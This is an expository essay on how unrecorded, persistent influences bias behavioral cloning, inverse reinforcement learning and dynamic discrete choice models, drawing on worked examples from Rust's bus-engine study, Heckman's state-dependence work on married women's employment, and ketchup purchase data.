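# Unobserved Confounding in Imitation Learning and Offline Reinforcement Learning, and Its Counterpart in Econometrics

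## Learning from recorded decisions when some of their causes are unrecorded

Imitation learning trains a program to act from a record of how someone else acted. Offline reinforcement learning starts from a similar record, with a score attached to each step, and looks for decisions that would score better than the recorded ones. Economists fit models to the same sort of record to infer what people want from what they choose. In all three cases, the people who made the decisions responded to some things that nobody recorded, and other unrecorded things interfered with what they did. When such an influence lasts from one decision to the next, or also affects outcomes, it creates correlations in the record that are easy to mistake for causation.

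*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who demonstrates how to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day. The log records the craft's position and the heading it actually flew, but not the wind. In an illustration with invented numbers, position is measured in metres to the right of the line, and the action is the sideways step the craft makes before the next reading. The pilot always tries to steer halfway back to the line, but the wind adds one metre to every step, to the right on half the flights and to the left on the rest. On a flight with rightward wind, the craft starts on the line and drifts 1 metre right. The pilot then steers half a metre left, but the wind pushes the craft a metre right, so it moves another half metre right. Wherever the log shows the craft 1 metre to the right,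 the next step therefore goes further right, even though the pilot was steering left.

The piloted craft settles 2 metres off the line, where the pilot's correction and the wind cancel. A program fitted to the log learns to steer right when the craft is to the right of the line. In the same wind, the program's steering adds to the wind's push, and the craft settles 4 metres off the line if the program extends its fitted rule in a straight line past 2 metres. The pilot is not at fault, and a longer log would not help.

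### States, actions and policies

The state s is the recorded information about the situation when a decision is made, and the action a is what the decision maker did. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Economists also use "policy" for taxes and regulations, but here it always means a decision rule. The reward r(s, a) measures how good the action was in that state, and the transition probability p(s' | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s'. A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, together with a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The history at time t is the sequence of all earlier states and actions, followed by the current state. The demonstrator is the person or system whose decisions are recorded, called the "expert" in machine learning and the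 "agent" in economics.

Behavioral cloning, the simplest use of such a record, treats the problem as supervised learning, with the state as input and the demonstrator's action as the output to predict. It does not assume that the demonstrator chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning does, because it looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would make sense. A program can then pursue that reward in situations outside the record. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that both methods rely on the record containing every variable the expert used to decide. Offline reinforcement learning uses a log that includes rewards, and learns or evaluates a policy from that log alone.

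The dynamic discrete choice model is the economists' version of inverse reinforcement learning. Its standard example is Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), published thirteen years before Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, gave Rust monthly odometer readings from December 1974 to May 1985 and a diary of repairs for 162 buses. Each month Zurcher either replaced a bus's engine or kept it going. Operations researchers had long computed the best replacement schedule from known costs. Rust described his task as the "inverse" problem of inferring the costs from the schedule.

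### The softmax rule

An optimal rule in a Markov decision process generally picks one action in each state. Zurcher replaced engines at anything from a little over 80,000 miles to more than 387,000, so no rule based on mileage alone could reproduce his choices. Rust's answer was to suppose that Zurcher saw more than the odometer. To the reward r(s, a) the model adds a private shock ε(a), one for each action, which the decision maker sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail) with scale σ and mean zero, the choice probabilities take a simple form:

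π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Machine learning calls this the softmax rule and economics the multinomial logit. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) V(s'), where V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

When two actions differ in Q by σ, the demonstrator picks the better one about 73% of the time. For a fixed difference in Q, that share approaches 100% as σ shrinks towards zero.

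Entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning derives the same softmax rule without private shocks. The demonstrator instead earns a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, measured by the entropy of the policy, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s). Maximising expected Q plus this bonus makes the log of each action's probability equal to Q up to a constant, which gives the softmax rule. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with shocks of unit scale and mean zero, and a bonus of weight one, the two models imply the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded trajectories, so no amount of recorded states and actions could distinguish them.

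The two literatures still explain the randomness in choices differently. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace it to unobserved state variables in the economists' model and to deliberate randomization by the demonstrator in inverse reinforcement learning. This difference matters more for unobserved confounding than the shared formula suggests. A researcher who attributes the randomness to unobserved variables can ask what they are and whether they are correlated over time, whereas deliberate randomization leaves no hidden cause to investigate.

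### Confounding and intervention

The simplest graph of confounding has three nodes. An arrow from X to Y represents the effect of interest, and arrows from a hidden variable U point to both X and Y. Different values of X come with different values of U, so comparing Y across recorded values of X mixes the effect of X with the effect of U.

In the quadcopter log, U is the wind, X is the position and Y is the action. The average recorded action at a given position is E[a | s], which is +0.5 at 1 metre right. The notation do(s) means setting the state from outside, for example by carrying the craft to that position regardless of the wind. The wind is then as likely to blow left as right, so its average contribution is zero and E[a | do(s)] is −0.5, which matches the pilot's own rule. Behavioral cloning estimates E[a | s], which here has the opposite sign to E[a | do(s)].

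The same diagram applies one step later, with the action as X and the result as Y. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a doctor who senses which patients are in a worse condition than the chart indicates and treats those patients more aggressively. For the expected reward R they contrast two averages over the hidden condition u:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

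E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

Suppose that half of the patients with a given chart are severe cases, that the chart doesn't record severity, and that the doctor treats 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises recovery from 30% to 50% among severe cases and from 80% to 90% among mild ones. If the doctor treated everyone, 70% would recover, compared with 55% if the doctor treated no one, so treatment raises the overall recovery rate by 15 percentage points. In the log, however, 58% of treated patients recover and 70% of untreated ones, so treatment appears to lower recovery by 12 points. Both comparisons average the same recovery rates for severe and mild cases, but the log weights them differently because severe cases make up 80% of treated patients and only 20% of untreated ones.

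The wind confounds the data only if it lasts, because it must first move the craft and then still be blowing when the craft makes its next step. The patient's condition can confound the data from a single visit, because it affects both the choice and the result.

### Rust's conditional independence assumption

Private shocks are hidden variables too, and in Rust's model they do no harm. The reason is an assumption about how they behave over time. Rawat and Rust write it as a factoring of the probability of next period's state and shock:

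p(s', ε' | s, ε, a) = g(ε' | s') p(s' | s, a)

The conditional independence assumption rules out two kinds of dependence. First, the new shock may depend on the new recorded state, but given that state it may not depend on the old shock, so unrecorded influences don't carry over from one period to the next. Second, the next state may depend on the present state and action but not on the present shock, so the shock affects later events only through the choice. Caltech *Lecture notes* on the bus paper observe that Zurcher's choices are therefore independent over time once the analyst knows the mileage. The likelihood of a whole record is then a product of one-period terms, and the analyst can average over each shock in the period where it occurs.

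Suppose Zurcher can tell a sound engine from a poor one by some sign that is not recorded in the diary, and that this quality u lasts as long as the engine. Given u, his choices are still independent from month to month. But the analyst cannot observe u and has to average over it, which leaves the choices correlated. Take two months with the same recorded state s, and suppose s is unrelated to u. The probability that he chooses action a in both months is the average of π(a | s, u)² over u, which exceeds the square of the one-month probability by the variance of π(a | s, u). Past choices therefore predict present ones without affecting them, which the economist James Heckman named spurious state dependence.

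The mix of engines also changes with mileage. Those still running at 300,000 miles will be disproportionately the sound ones, and an analyst who leaves out quality will attribute their low replacement rate to Zurcher's attitude to mileage. Rust recognized this problem. He restricted the main analysis to the four most recently acquired groups of buses, 104 in all, partly because they looked the most alike, and he let the parameters differ between groups. His method did not account for differences among buses within a group. Many applied results depend on the independence assumption, which Rawat and Rust call restrictive and say is driven by computational convenience.

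### Kinds of hidden variable

Persistent hidden variables differ in whether the demonstrator knows them and whether they change. A fixed type is known to the demonstrator and stays the same throughout a person's history or one episode of a task. Economists call differences in fixed type unobserved heterogeneity. Changing private information is also known to the demonstrator, but it drifts while remaining correlated from one period to the next. Persistent noise lasts over several steps of the record, but the demonstrator doesn't know about it, respond to it, or intend its effects.

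*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives an example with two kinds of unrecorded cause. An airline's pricing staff set profit margins using private information about seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset lacks. Operating costs, which the staff do not know when they choose the margin, add noise to the final price. Both causes make prices correlate over time, but a learner should treat them in opposite ways. Responding to the season is part of the staff's skill, so a good imitator would try to infer the season from recent history and respond as they do. It should not reproduce the cost fluctuations, because the staff did not intend them.

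If the unrecorded variable is a fixed type, every past decision is evidence about it, so a long record can come close to revealing it. History helps less when the variable drifts, because older decisions become less informative about its current value.

The second question, which arises in all of these cases, is whether the hidden variable also affects outcomes directly, where an outcome is the next recorded state or the result that the analyst scores. In the quadcopter example, as Swamy and colleagues model it, the wind affects the craft's motion only by altering the step the craft takes. The patient's condition, by contrast, affects recovery directly.

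| Hidden variable | Reaches outcomes only through the action | Also affects outcomes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed type, known to the demonstrator | A doctor's settled preference between two equivalent drugs | An inherited weakness that the doctor suspects in a patient |
| Changing private information, known to the demonstrator | Which of two equivalent drugs the pharmacy has this week | The season, in airline pricing |
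| Persistent noise, unknown to the demonstrator | Wind that alters the heading flown | An undiagnosed second illness that changes both who gets treated and who recovers |

### What the analyst wants to know

How much harm a hidden variable does depends on how the analyst uses the record. A rival airline that wants to guess next week's fares only needs to forecast what the demonstrator will do. The right quantity for this is E[a | s] or, better, the average action given the whole history. Confounding is not a problem for this forecast. If costs were high last week and costs persist, last week's fare helps predict next week's, even though the costs are unrecorded. The forecast holds as long as the same people keep making the decisions under the same conditions.

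Once a policy is deployed, the learner's own actions produce the states it meets, so the target becomes E[a | do(s)], what the demonstrator would do on average if placed in that state. If the demonstrator had private information, even this target is only second best. Shao and colleagues aim for the demonstrator's policy averaged over the missing variable given the history, because an imitator that cannot see that variable, such as the season, can at best make an informed guess.

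Economists more often want the reward itself, to predict behaviour under arrangements that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite work on Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has hardly varied the rate, so past data contain almost no different rates to compare. With an estimate of what car owners value, economists could compute how owners would respond to a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax. But behaviour alone does not determine the reward, even when nothing persistent is hidden. As van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, adding any function c(s) of the present state to the reward, and subtracting the discounted value of c expected in the next state, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Choosing among these rewards requires an outside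 assumption, such as a known payoff for one action in every state.

The remaining aim is to learn the value of a new policy, which is the expected total discounted reward if someone set each action by that policy, E[Σ β^t R_t | do(a_t = π(s_t))]. This can be easier to learn than the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, under the softmax model, the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities can replace the unknown reward and still give the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions stay the same. Their result assumes that shocks are independent over time. An analyst whose data include rewards doesn't need the softmax model, but then has the doctor's problem at every step, because a hidden condition may have prompted the action, changed the reward and altered the next state.

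## True and spurious state dependence

Data can be misleading even when they contain no rewards and record only whether each person was unemployed in each year. People who were unemployed last year are more likely than others to be unemployed this year, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives two explanations. The first is true state dependence, in which a spell of unemployment changes a person's skills, preferences or opportunities, so that they now behave differently from an otherwise identical person who kept a job. The second is spurious state dependence, in which people differ in some lasting, unrecorded way that affects their risk of unemployment, and those who were unemployed last year tend to be those who were already at greater risk. Lasting differences among Zurcher's engines would also produce spurious state dependence.

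The variable u stands for the unrecorded differences between people. With true state dependence, P(a_t = 1 | do(a_{t−1} = 1), u) differs from P(a_t = 1 | do(a_{t−1} = 0), u), so forcing a different choice on the same person last year would have changed the probability of this year's choice. When the dependence is purely spurious, these two probabilities are equal for every person, yet P(a_t = 1 | a_{t−1} = 1) still exceeds P(a_t = 1 | a_{t−1} = 0) in data pooled across people.

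Economists in the 1970s disagreed about whether relieving unemployment for a short time also lowers it in the long run. Edmund Phelps argued that it does, because people who stay in work keep gaining experience. Cripps and Tarling, studying unemployment in Britain, assumed that some people are more prone to unemployment than others and that a spell of it does not change a person's later risk, which implies that the same policy has no long-run effect. Both accounts are consistent with the fact that unemployment tends to recur in the same people.

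### Four urns

Heckman used urns of red and black balls to separate the possibilities. Each person owns an urn and draws one ball per period. A red ball means that the event happens, for example that the person works that year or has an accident.

In the first scheme, all the urns have the same contents and everyone puts the ball back after drawing, so a person's past draws don't help predict their next one.

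In the second case, people still put the ball back, but their urns contain different shares of red balls. Someone whose urn is 90% red draws red most years, while someone whose urn is 10% red rarely does. Drawing does not change what is in the urn, but a run of reds is evidence that the person's urn is mostly red, so it raises the predicted probability that the next draw is red.

The urns in the third scheme start identical, but each red draw adds more red balls to the urn. This is the only one of the four schemes with true state dependence. It fits on-the-job training, where each year of work makes another year of work more likely. In a variant, only the first red draw in a run adds balls and the next black draw removes them, which corresponds to a fixed cost of entering the labour force.

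The fourth scheme also begins with identical urns. After every draw, each person replaces a random handful of balls with balls from a large mixed stock. The contents of the urns gradually diverge, but the colours drawn have no effect on them. A red ball drawn last year is good evidence about what the urn contains this year, but one drawn ten years ago is almost useless.

The past therefore predicts the future in every scheme except the first. Even with a complete record of draws, we sometimes can't tell whether urns differ across people or change with each draw. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of three is 1/4. Now suppose that draws change nothing, but the share p of red balls is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people. The chances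 of two and three reds are then the averages of p² and p³, which are also 1/3 and 1/4. The two schemes give every sequence of draws the same probability. Statisticians call the urn in the first example a Pólya urn, and Heckman notes that it is always equivalent in this way to fixed urns whose red shares follow a Beta distribution. His third scheme has no such equivalent because only red draws add balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains one red ball after each red draw, red-then-black has probability 1/6 and black-then-red has probability 1/4, whereas with fixed urns the two would be equally likely.

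Statisticians first met the problem in accident records. They tried to determine whether one accident makes a worker more likely to have another, or whether some workers are accident-prone to begin with, by counting how many workers had no accidents, one, two and so on. Heckman traces the first systematic treatment to William Feller in 1943 and to Bates and Neyman in 1951. Bates and Neyman proved that such counts cannot distinguish the two explanations and that the analyst needs each person's history of events. Economists and statisticians had been slower to accept the more general idea that unexplained differences have a structure of their own. Nerlove (2014), in *Individual Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, follows this idea from the nineteenth-century astronomer George Biddell Airy to Heckman.

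### Two types and no habit

Suppose half of a population chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 in every period and the other half with probability 0.1, whatever they did before, so nobody has a habit. Of the people who chose 1 last period, nine in ten belong to the first half, so the share who choose 1 again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Among those who chose 0 last period, the share who choose 1 is 0.18.

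An analyst with two periods of data could explain these figures with a single Markov chain, in which everyone's next choice depends only on their last one. The chain fits the data exactly if everyone repeats their last choice with probability 0.82. But if a government intervened to make everyone choose 1 this period, 82% would choose 1 next period under the Markov chain, compared with only 50% if people are of two fixed types.

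A third period distinguishes the accounts. The sequences below assume that half the population initially chooses 1. The four sequences not shown are mirror images of these and have the same probabilities.

| Choices in three periods | Two fixed types | Single Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.365 | 0.336 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.045 | 0.016 |

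Someone who chose 0 and then 1 is equally likely to be of either type, so the chance of another 1 is 50%. After two 1s it is 89%. In the Markov chain both figures are 82%, because only the last choice matters. With fixed types, the three sequences of three choices that contain exactly two 1s are equally likely, because each person's choices are independent and have the same probabilities every time. An analyst can test this by checking whether sequences that contain the same choices in different orders are equally common.

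### When the types drift

Failing that test rules out fixed types as the only explanation, but it does not establish habit. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) lists three possible causes of the failure: true state dependence, correlated shocks, and types that change.

As an extreme case, suppose a person's choice each year depends entirely on whether an elderly parent needs care. The parent's need for care stays the same the next year with probability 0.82 and changes with probability 0.18, regardless of what the person chose. The recorded choices then form exactly the Markov chain in the table. Past choices have no effect on later ones, but this could not be learned from the recorded choices, however many years they covered.

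Milder drift gives intermediate figures. If the two types choose 1 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and people switch type in about one period in ten, the two-period record is the same as before, P(1,1,1) is 0.348 and P(1,0,1) is 0.028. Fixed types with a genuine habit can produce the same figures. One type chooses 1 with probability 0.89 after a 1 and 0.52 after a 0. For the other type, these probabilities are 0.48 and 0.11. Both types have settled into their long-run pattern. The two descriptions agree on all eight three-period sequences, even though a past choice has no effect in the first and raises the chance of choosing 1 by 37 percentage points in the second.

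A fourth period would distinguish these two, because the correlation between choices keeps falling as the gap between them grows under drift but levels off with fixed types. At a gap of three periods, it is 0.40 with drift and 0.46 with fixed types and habit. But if an analyst allows for both drift and habit, more than one explanation can again fit the same data. Current methods usually exclude drift by assumption. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, let the fixed types follow any distribution and need at least three periods after the first to separate them from habit, but they assume the remaining shocks are independent over time.

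### The bias in a pooled regression

Few applied researchers tabulate sequences. More often they regress the present choice on past ones. Let d_it be 1 if person i works in period t and 0 otherwise, and let h_it be the number of earlier periods in which that person worked. Heckman starts from

d_it = φ_i + δ h_it + U_it

where φ_i is the person's own propensity to work, U_it is fresh noise and δ measures true state dependence. An analyst who pools everyone and fits one common intercept leaves the difference between φ_i and its average in the error term. For a given period, the least-squares estimate of δ then converges to

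δ + Cov(h, φ) / Var(h)

The covariance is positive, because people with a high propensity to work have worked more often. So the estimate is too high, and is positive even when δ is zero. In the two-type example with one past period, the covariance is the variance of the propensities, 0.16, and the variance of last period's choice is 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.64, the difference between 0.82 and 0.18.

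A longer history does not remove this bias. With two past periods instead of one, the bias per period of work falls from 0.64 to 0.39, but only because each period is a smaller part of the record. The coefficient on the share of past periods worked rises from 0.64 to 0.78, and it approaches 1 as the record lengthens, because the share becomes an almost exact measure of the person's type.

The error also spreads to other variables. Suppose the analyst adds the number of children c, which lowers the chance of working and is unrelated to φ. With D = Var(c) Var(h) − Cov(c, h)², which is positive, the biases are:

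- in the effect of past work, Var(c) Cov(h, φ) / D
- in the effect of children, −Cov(c, h) Cov(h, φ) / D

Women with more children have usually worked less, so Cov(c, h) is negative and the second bias is positive. Since the true effect of children is negative, the regression understates it. The regression counts part of children's effect on employment as the effect of not having worked before. Giving each person a separate intercept removes φ_i from the error but introduces another bias when records are short.

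### Married women's employment

Heckman applied the distinction to married women in the United States, some of whom worked year after year while others never did. From the Michigan Panel Survey of Income Dynamics, which interviewed the same families every year, he took white women who stayed married to the same husband through seven years of the survey. In 1968, 198 of them were aged 45 to 59 and 332 were aged 30 to 44. He counted a woman as working in a given year if she worked for money at any time that year. He fitted his models to data from 1968, 1969 and 1970. Of the older women, 78 worked in all three years and 87 in none.

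The raw counts are evidence against an explanation based on fixed types alone. Of the younger women, 49 worked in exactly two of the three years, and only 5 of these had their gap in the middle. If each woman's propensity to work and her circumstances had stayed fixed, about 16 of the 49 should have had it there. A single Markov chain fitted to the younger women's counts predicts that 125 of them would work in all three years, which is the number who did. Heckman concluded that one year's work probably did not cause the next year's for these women, although it might well have, judging by the sequences alone.

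His model is a probit with correlated errors. A woman works in year t if the index

V_it = Z_it β + δ h_it + ε_it

is above zero. Z contains her education, her children, the family's other income, local wages and unemployment, and the national unemployment rate for men in their prime. The count h covers only years since 1968. Heckman handled earlier work with a prediction from other variables, a rough answer to the initial conditions problem of a record that begins in mid-career. The hidden term ε is normally distributed and may be correlated from year to year. In computing the probability of each year's choice, Heckman used the distribution of ε given the woman's earlier choices, so the calculation already allows for the tendency of women who have worked before to have a high ε.

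In the most general version, ε can have any pattern of correlation across the three years. For the older women, the estimated correlations were about 0.92 between neighbouring years and 0.85 between the first year and the third. Fixed types would make all three correlations equal. If ε drifts at a constant rate, the correlation over two years should be the product of the two one-year correlations, which is 0.84. Heckman therefore preferred a first-order Markov model, ε_it = ρ ε_i,t−1 + noise, with ρ estimated at 0.87. The model narrowly passed his test against a more general model with constant variances, with a statistic of 5.25 against a critical value of 5.99.

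When Heckman left out hidden differences between women, the coefficient on each recent year of work was 1.46. In his most general model it was 0.136. For a woman with a 50% chance of working, one more year of experience raises that chance to 93% with the first coefficient and to 55% with the second. Heckman described the first coefficient as overstated by a factor of ten. But in the Markov model he went on to prefer, the coefficient is 0.273, which raises the chance from 50% to 61%. Compared with that model, the overstatement is a little over fivefold.

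The smaller coefficients are very imprecise. The estimate of 0.273 is only 1.5 times its standard error, and 0.136 is less than one standard error from zero. Heckman relied instead on a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without recent experience. It rejects a zero effect at the 5% level in the Markov model but only at the 10% level in the most general one. For the younger women, the Markov model gives 0.116, about one standard error from zero, compared with 1.14 when Heckman ignored hidden differences. The evidence that the usual shortcut exaggerates state dependence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these data contain any.

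All of this assumes that ε can affect choices but choices do not affect ε, an assumption Heckman singled out as untested. It could fail in his own example, because women may train more in years when they work, and nobody recorded the training. Past work would then raise ε, and some of what the model counts as hidden difference would be true state dependence. Past choices can also change the recorded variables. For instance, a woman who works may put off having children, but Heckman took the number of children as given. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) includes this kind of feedback in its model.

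Later studies of women's employment also show that results depend heavily on allowing for drift. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* recounts that Hyslop found in 1999 that adding correlated errors to a model with fixed types and state dependence made the fixed types look far less important. He could then no longer reject Heckman's assumption about children. The same paper also allows for mistakes in the employment records, and a fairly small error rate overturns that result. A single misrecorded year looks like a woman leaving work and coming straight back, which may make lasting differences seem less permanent than they are.

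The same question arises outside the labour market. A household may keep buying the same soft drink out of habit or because it has always liked that drink best. Dano and colleagues apply their method to such purchases, and they too conclude that estimates of state dependence need to control for lasting differences in taste.

### Forecasts for 1971 to 1973

Because last year's employment partly reflects hidden type, an analyst might use it as a stand-in for that type. Heckman tested this approach by forecasting how many of the 198 older women would follow each of eight patterns of work over the next three years. One of the models he compared was his earlier one with Robert Willis, which assumed fixed types and no effect of recent work. A lower chi-square means a better fit across all eight patterns.

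| Model | No years worked | One or two years | All three years | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual numbers | 96 | 26 | 76 | |
| Drifting differences and recent work | 94 | 42 | 62 | 48.5 |
| Fixed types, no recent work (Heckman and Willis) | 140 | 23 | 35 | 66.3 |
| Recent work, no hidden differences | 145 | 51 | 2 | 4,419 |
| Neither | 36 | 125 | 37 | 221.8 |

Using recent work as a stand-in did far worse than using no stand-in. The model with neither hidden differences nor habit also failed, but more predictably. Nothing in it holds a woman to one pattern, so it predicted that 125 women would move in or out of work, when only 26 did.

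The figure of 4,419 is probably due in large part to the particular years studied. In that model each percentage point of national unemployment lowers the index by 1.30, and the rate for prime-age men rose from an average of 1.7% in the estimation years to 2.9% in 1971. The model forecast that about 4 of the 198 women would work in 1971, but 91 did. The inflated coefficient on recent work may also explain why the estimated effect of unemployment is so large. Recent experience starts at zero for everyone in 1968 and can only grow, so a model that gives it so much weight will predict too much employment in 1970 unless another variable offsets it, and unemployment was rising at the time. If unemployment had been steadier, the same stand-in might have forecast tolerably well. The result still supports a narrower version of Heckman's warning, that the shortcut can fail badly when conditions change.

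The preferred model did not forecast well either. With eight patterns, a chi-square above about 14 rejects a model at the 5% level. Heckman credited the preferred model's advantage over the Heckman and Willis model to better forecasts of women moving in and out of work, but in his table the older model's forecast for that group was closer, at 23 women against an actual 26. The older model fit worse overall mainly because it predicted that only 35 women would work in all three years, when 76 did.

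### Lagged outcomes and correlated errors

Heckman compared the whole problem to one that econometricians already knew from distributed lag models, in which the effect of a change is spread over several periods and the errors are correlated over time. A simple version has a continuous outcome y, such as hours worked:

y_t = γ y_{t−1} + u_t, where u_t = ρ u_{t−1} + e_t

Here γ is the true effect of the last outcome, ρ is the persistence of the hidden influence, and e_t is fresh noise. Substituting one equation into the other gives

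y_t = (γ + ρ) y_{t−1} − γρ y_{t−2} + e_t

Swapping γ and ρ leaves this equation unchanged, so no record, however long, can distinguish a strong habit with slightly persistent noise from a weak habit with very persistent noise. Recording an outside influence x with effect β makes it possible to distinguish them, provided that x is unrelated to the hidden influence. Adding βx_t to the first equation adds βx_t − βρ x_{t−1} to the combined one, so the coefficients on the present and previous x together determine ρ. Past values of x can also serve as instruments for the past outcome, because they affected it and influence the present outcome only through it once the present x is in the equation.

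## How hidden differences between demonstrators distort an inferred reward

When people tend to repeat their last choice, a reward model without hidden types can fit the pattern only by attributing to them a preference for repetition. If the state dependence is spurious, nobody has that preference, and the inferred reward misleads anyone who uses it to predict or plan.

In the earlier two-type population, each person chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on their type, whatever they did before, so people repeat 82% of their choices. If the private shocks have unit scale, each person values their favourite action ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 more than the other.

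Now suppose an analyst fits one softmax model to everyone, with the last action x as the state. The reward is θ for repeating the last action and zero for switching. The next state is simply the action just taken, so

Q(x, a) = θ·1{a = x} + β V(a)

where 1{a = x} equals 1 when the person repeats and 0 otherwise. The two actions are mirror images in these data, so V(0) = V(1) and the continuation values cancel when we compare repeating with switching. The log odds of repeating are then just θ:

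θ = ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.52

The discount factor drops out, so the analyst infers the same false bonus for repeating an action whether the demonstrators are patient or care only about today.

The problem doesn't depend on symmetry, which only simplifies the arithmetic. Aguirregabiria and Carro point out in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) that the continuation value in a model of this kind depends on the current choice but not on the previous one. Subtracting the log odds of choosing 1 after a 0 from the log odds of choosing 1 after a 1 therefore removes the continuation value. The difference here is 1.52 − (−1.52), about 3.03 or twice the bonus, and a softmax model without types has to attribute all of it to the previous choice.

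### Forcing a choice

Aguirregabiria and Carro describe an experiment that would measure true state dependence among firms deciding whether to operate in a market. The experimenter randomly assigns each firm to operate or stay out, then compares the shares of the two groups that choose to operate one period later. For the two-type population, the fitted reward has the same error as the single Markov chain, predicting a gap of 64 percentage points between the groups when the true gap is zero.

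The fitted model also predicts that the effect lasts. It predicts that 70% of the people pushed into action 1 once will choose it two periods later, and 63% three periods later. Over all later periods, the predicted effect adds up to 0.89 extra choices of action 1 per person pushed, when the true number is zero. A government that used this model to evaluate a one-off subsidy would expect most of the benefit to come after the subsidy ended.

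Checking the model's one-step predictions would not expose the error. The analyst could fit the reward to half of the people, predict each choice in the other half from that person's previous choice, and find the 82% exactly right, because both halves contain the same mix of types. The prediction stays right as long as people choose for themselves, because their last action is evidence about their type only if they chose it.

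### Planning with the phantom bonus

People use inferred rewards to make recommendations to others. Rawat and Rust cite a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips and then used to recommend routes. In the two-type population, a planner might likewise choose everyone's action from now on to maximise the reward that the analyst inferred.

The planner's best plan is to repeat each person's last action forever, which appears to earn 1.52 per person per period. This works fairly well because nine people in ten get their preferred action. The other tenth happened to pick their less preferred action just before the planner took over, and the planner keeps them on it.

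The plan gets much worse if one action is slightly cheaper to provide. Suppose it is action 1, and the planner's discount factor is 0.9. Under the inferred reward, a person moved from action 0 to action 1 misses one bonus of 1.52, after which repeating action 1 is as good as repeating action 0 was. That loss is equivalent to 0.15 per period, so the move seems justified if it saves more than that per period. But nine in ten of the people moved prefer action 0 and lose 2.20 in every period, while the tenth gains 2.20. The average loss is 1.76 per period, more than eleven times the planner's estimate.

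### Habit, switching cost or taste

Even when past choices do affect later ones, a fitted bonus for repeating a choice doesn't show why. Aguirregabiria (2022), in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, puts habits and the cost of switching brands into a single term of the utility function. In the example above, we have little reason to separate the two if we observe only choices. Paying people 1.52 whenever they repeat leads to the same choices as charging them 1.52 whenever they switch, because the rewards differ only by a constant amount per period.

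The distinction still matters to someone who acts on these people's behalf. Suppose a shopping service orders groceries for a household that has bought the same coffee for months:

- If this is habit, the household likes the coffee more because it has been drinking it. A cheaper coffee might disappoint at first, but the household could come to like it just as much, so a trial makes sense.
- With a switching cost, the household may not care much for its coffee and may stay only because comparing brands is a nuisance. The service can do the comparing and then let the household choose.
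- If the household simply prefers this coffee, the service should keep ordering it. A trial would give the household a worse coffee for as long as it lasted and would not change its taste.

Firms setting prices face a similar problem. Levine and Seiler explain in VoxEU's *Identifying state dependence in brand choice* that strong state dependence would let a firm win customers with a temporary discount and keep them after raising the price again. If loyalty comes mainly from lasting tastes, the discount has less long-term effect because customers go on buying the product they prefer.

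### Ketchup and bottled water

Aguirregabiria and Carro measured how much of the brand loyalty in ketchup purchases is state dependence. A scanner panel recorded 9,562 purchases by 996 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 123 weeks from 1986 to 1988. They measured persistence as the share of a brand's buyers who buy it again next time, minus the brand's share of all purchases. For Heinz, these shares are 79% and 67%, so the persistence to be explained is 12 percentage points.

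They then estimated how often households would choose a brand if every household, whatever its tastes, had bought that brand last time. State dependence accounts for the amount by which this rate exceeds the brand's ordinary share, and differences in taste account for the rest of the persistence. Their method allows tastes to follow any distribution. They split the purchase records into stretches of six or eight purchases and estimated the effect with each.

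| Brand | Share of purchases (%) | Persistence (points) | Due to state dependence, six purchases | Due to state dependence, eight purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 66.7 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hunt's | 15.6 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Del Monte | 12.2 | 21.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Store brand | 5.5 | 21.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Differences in taste therefore account for nearly all of the persistence. The standard errors on the state-dependence figures are between 0.7 and 1.1 points, so all four figures are less than two standard errors from zero with stretches of six purchases, while those for Hunt's and the store brand are at least two standard errors from zero with stretches of eight.

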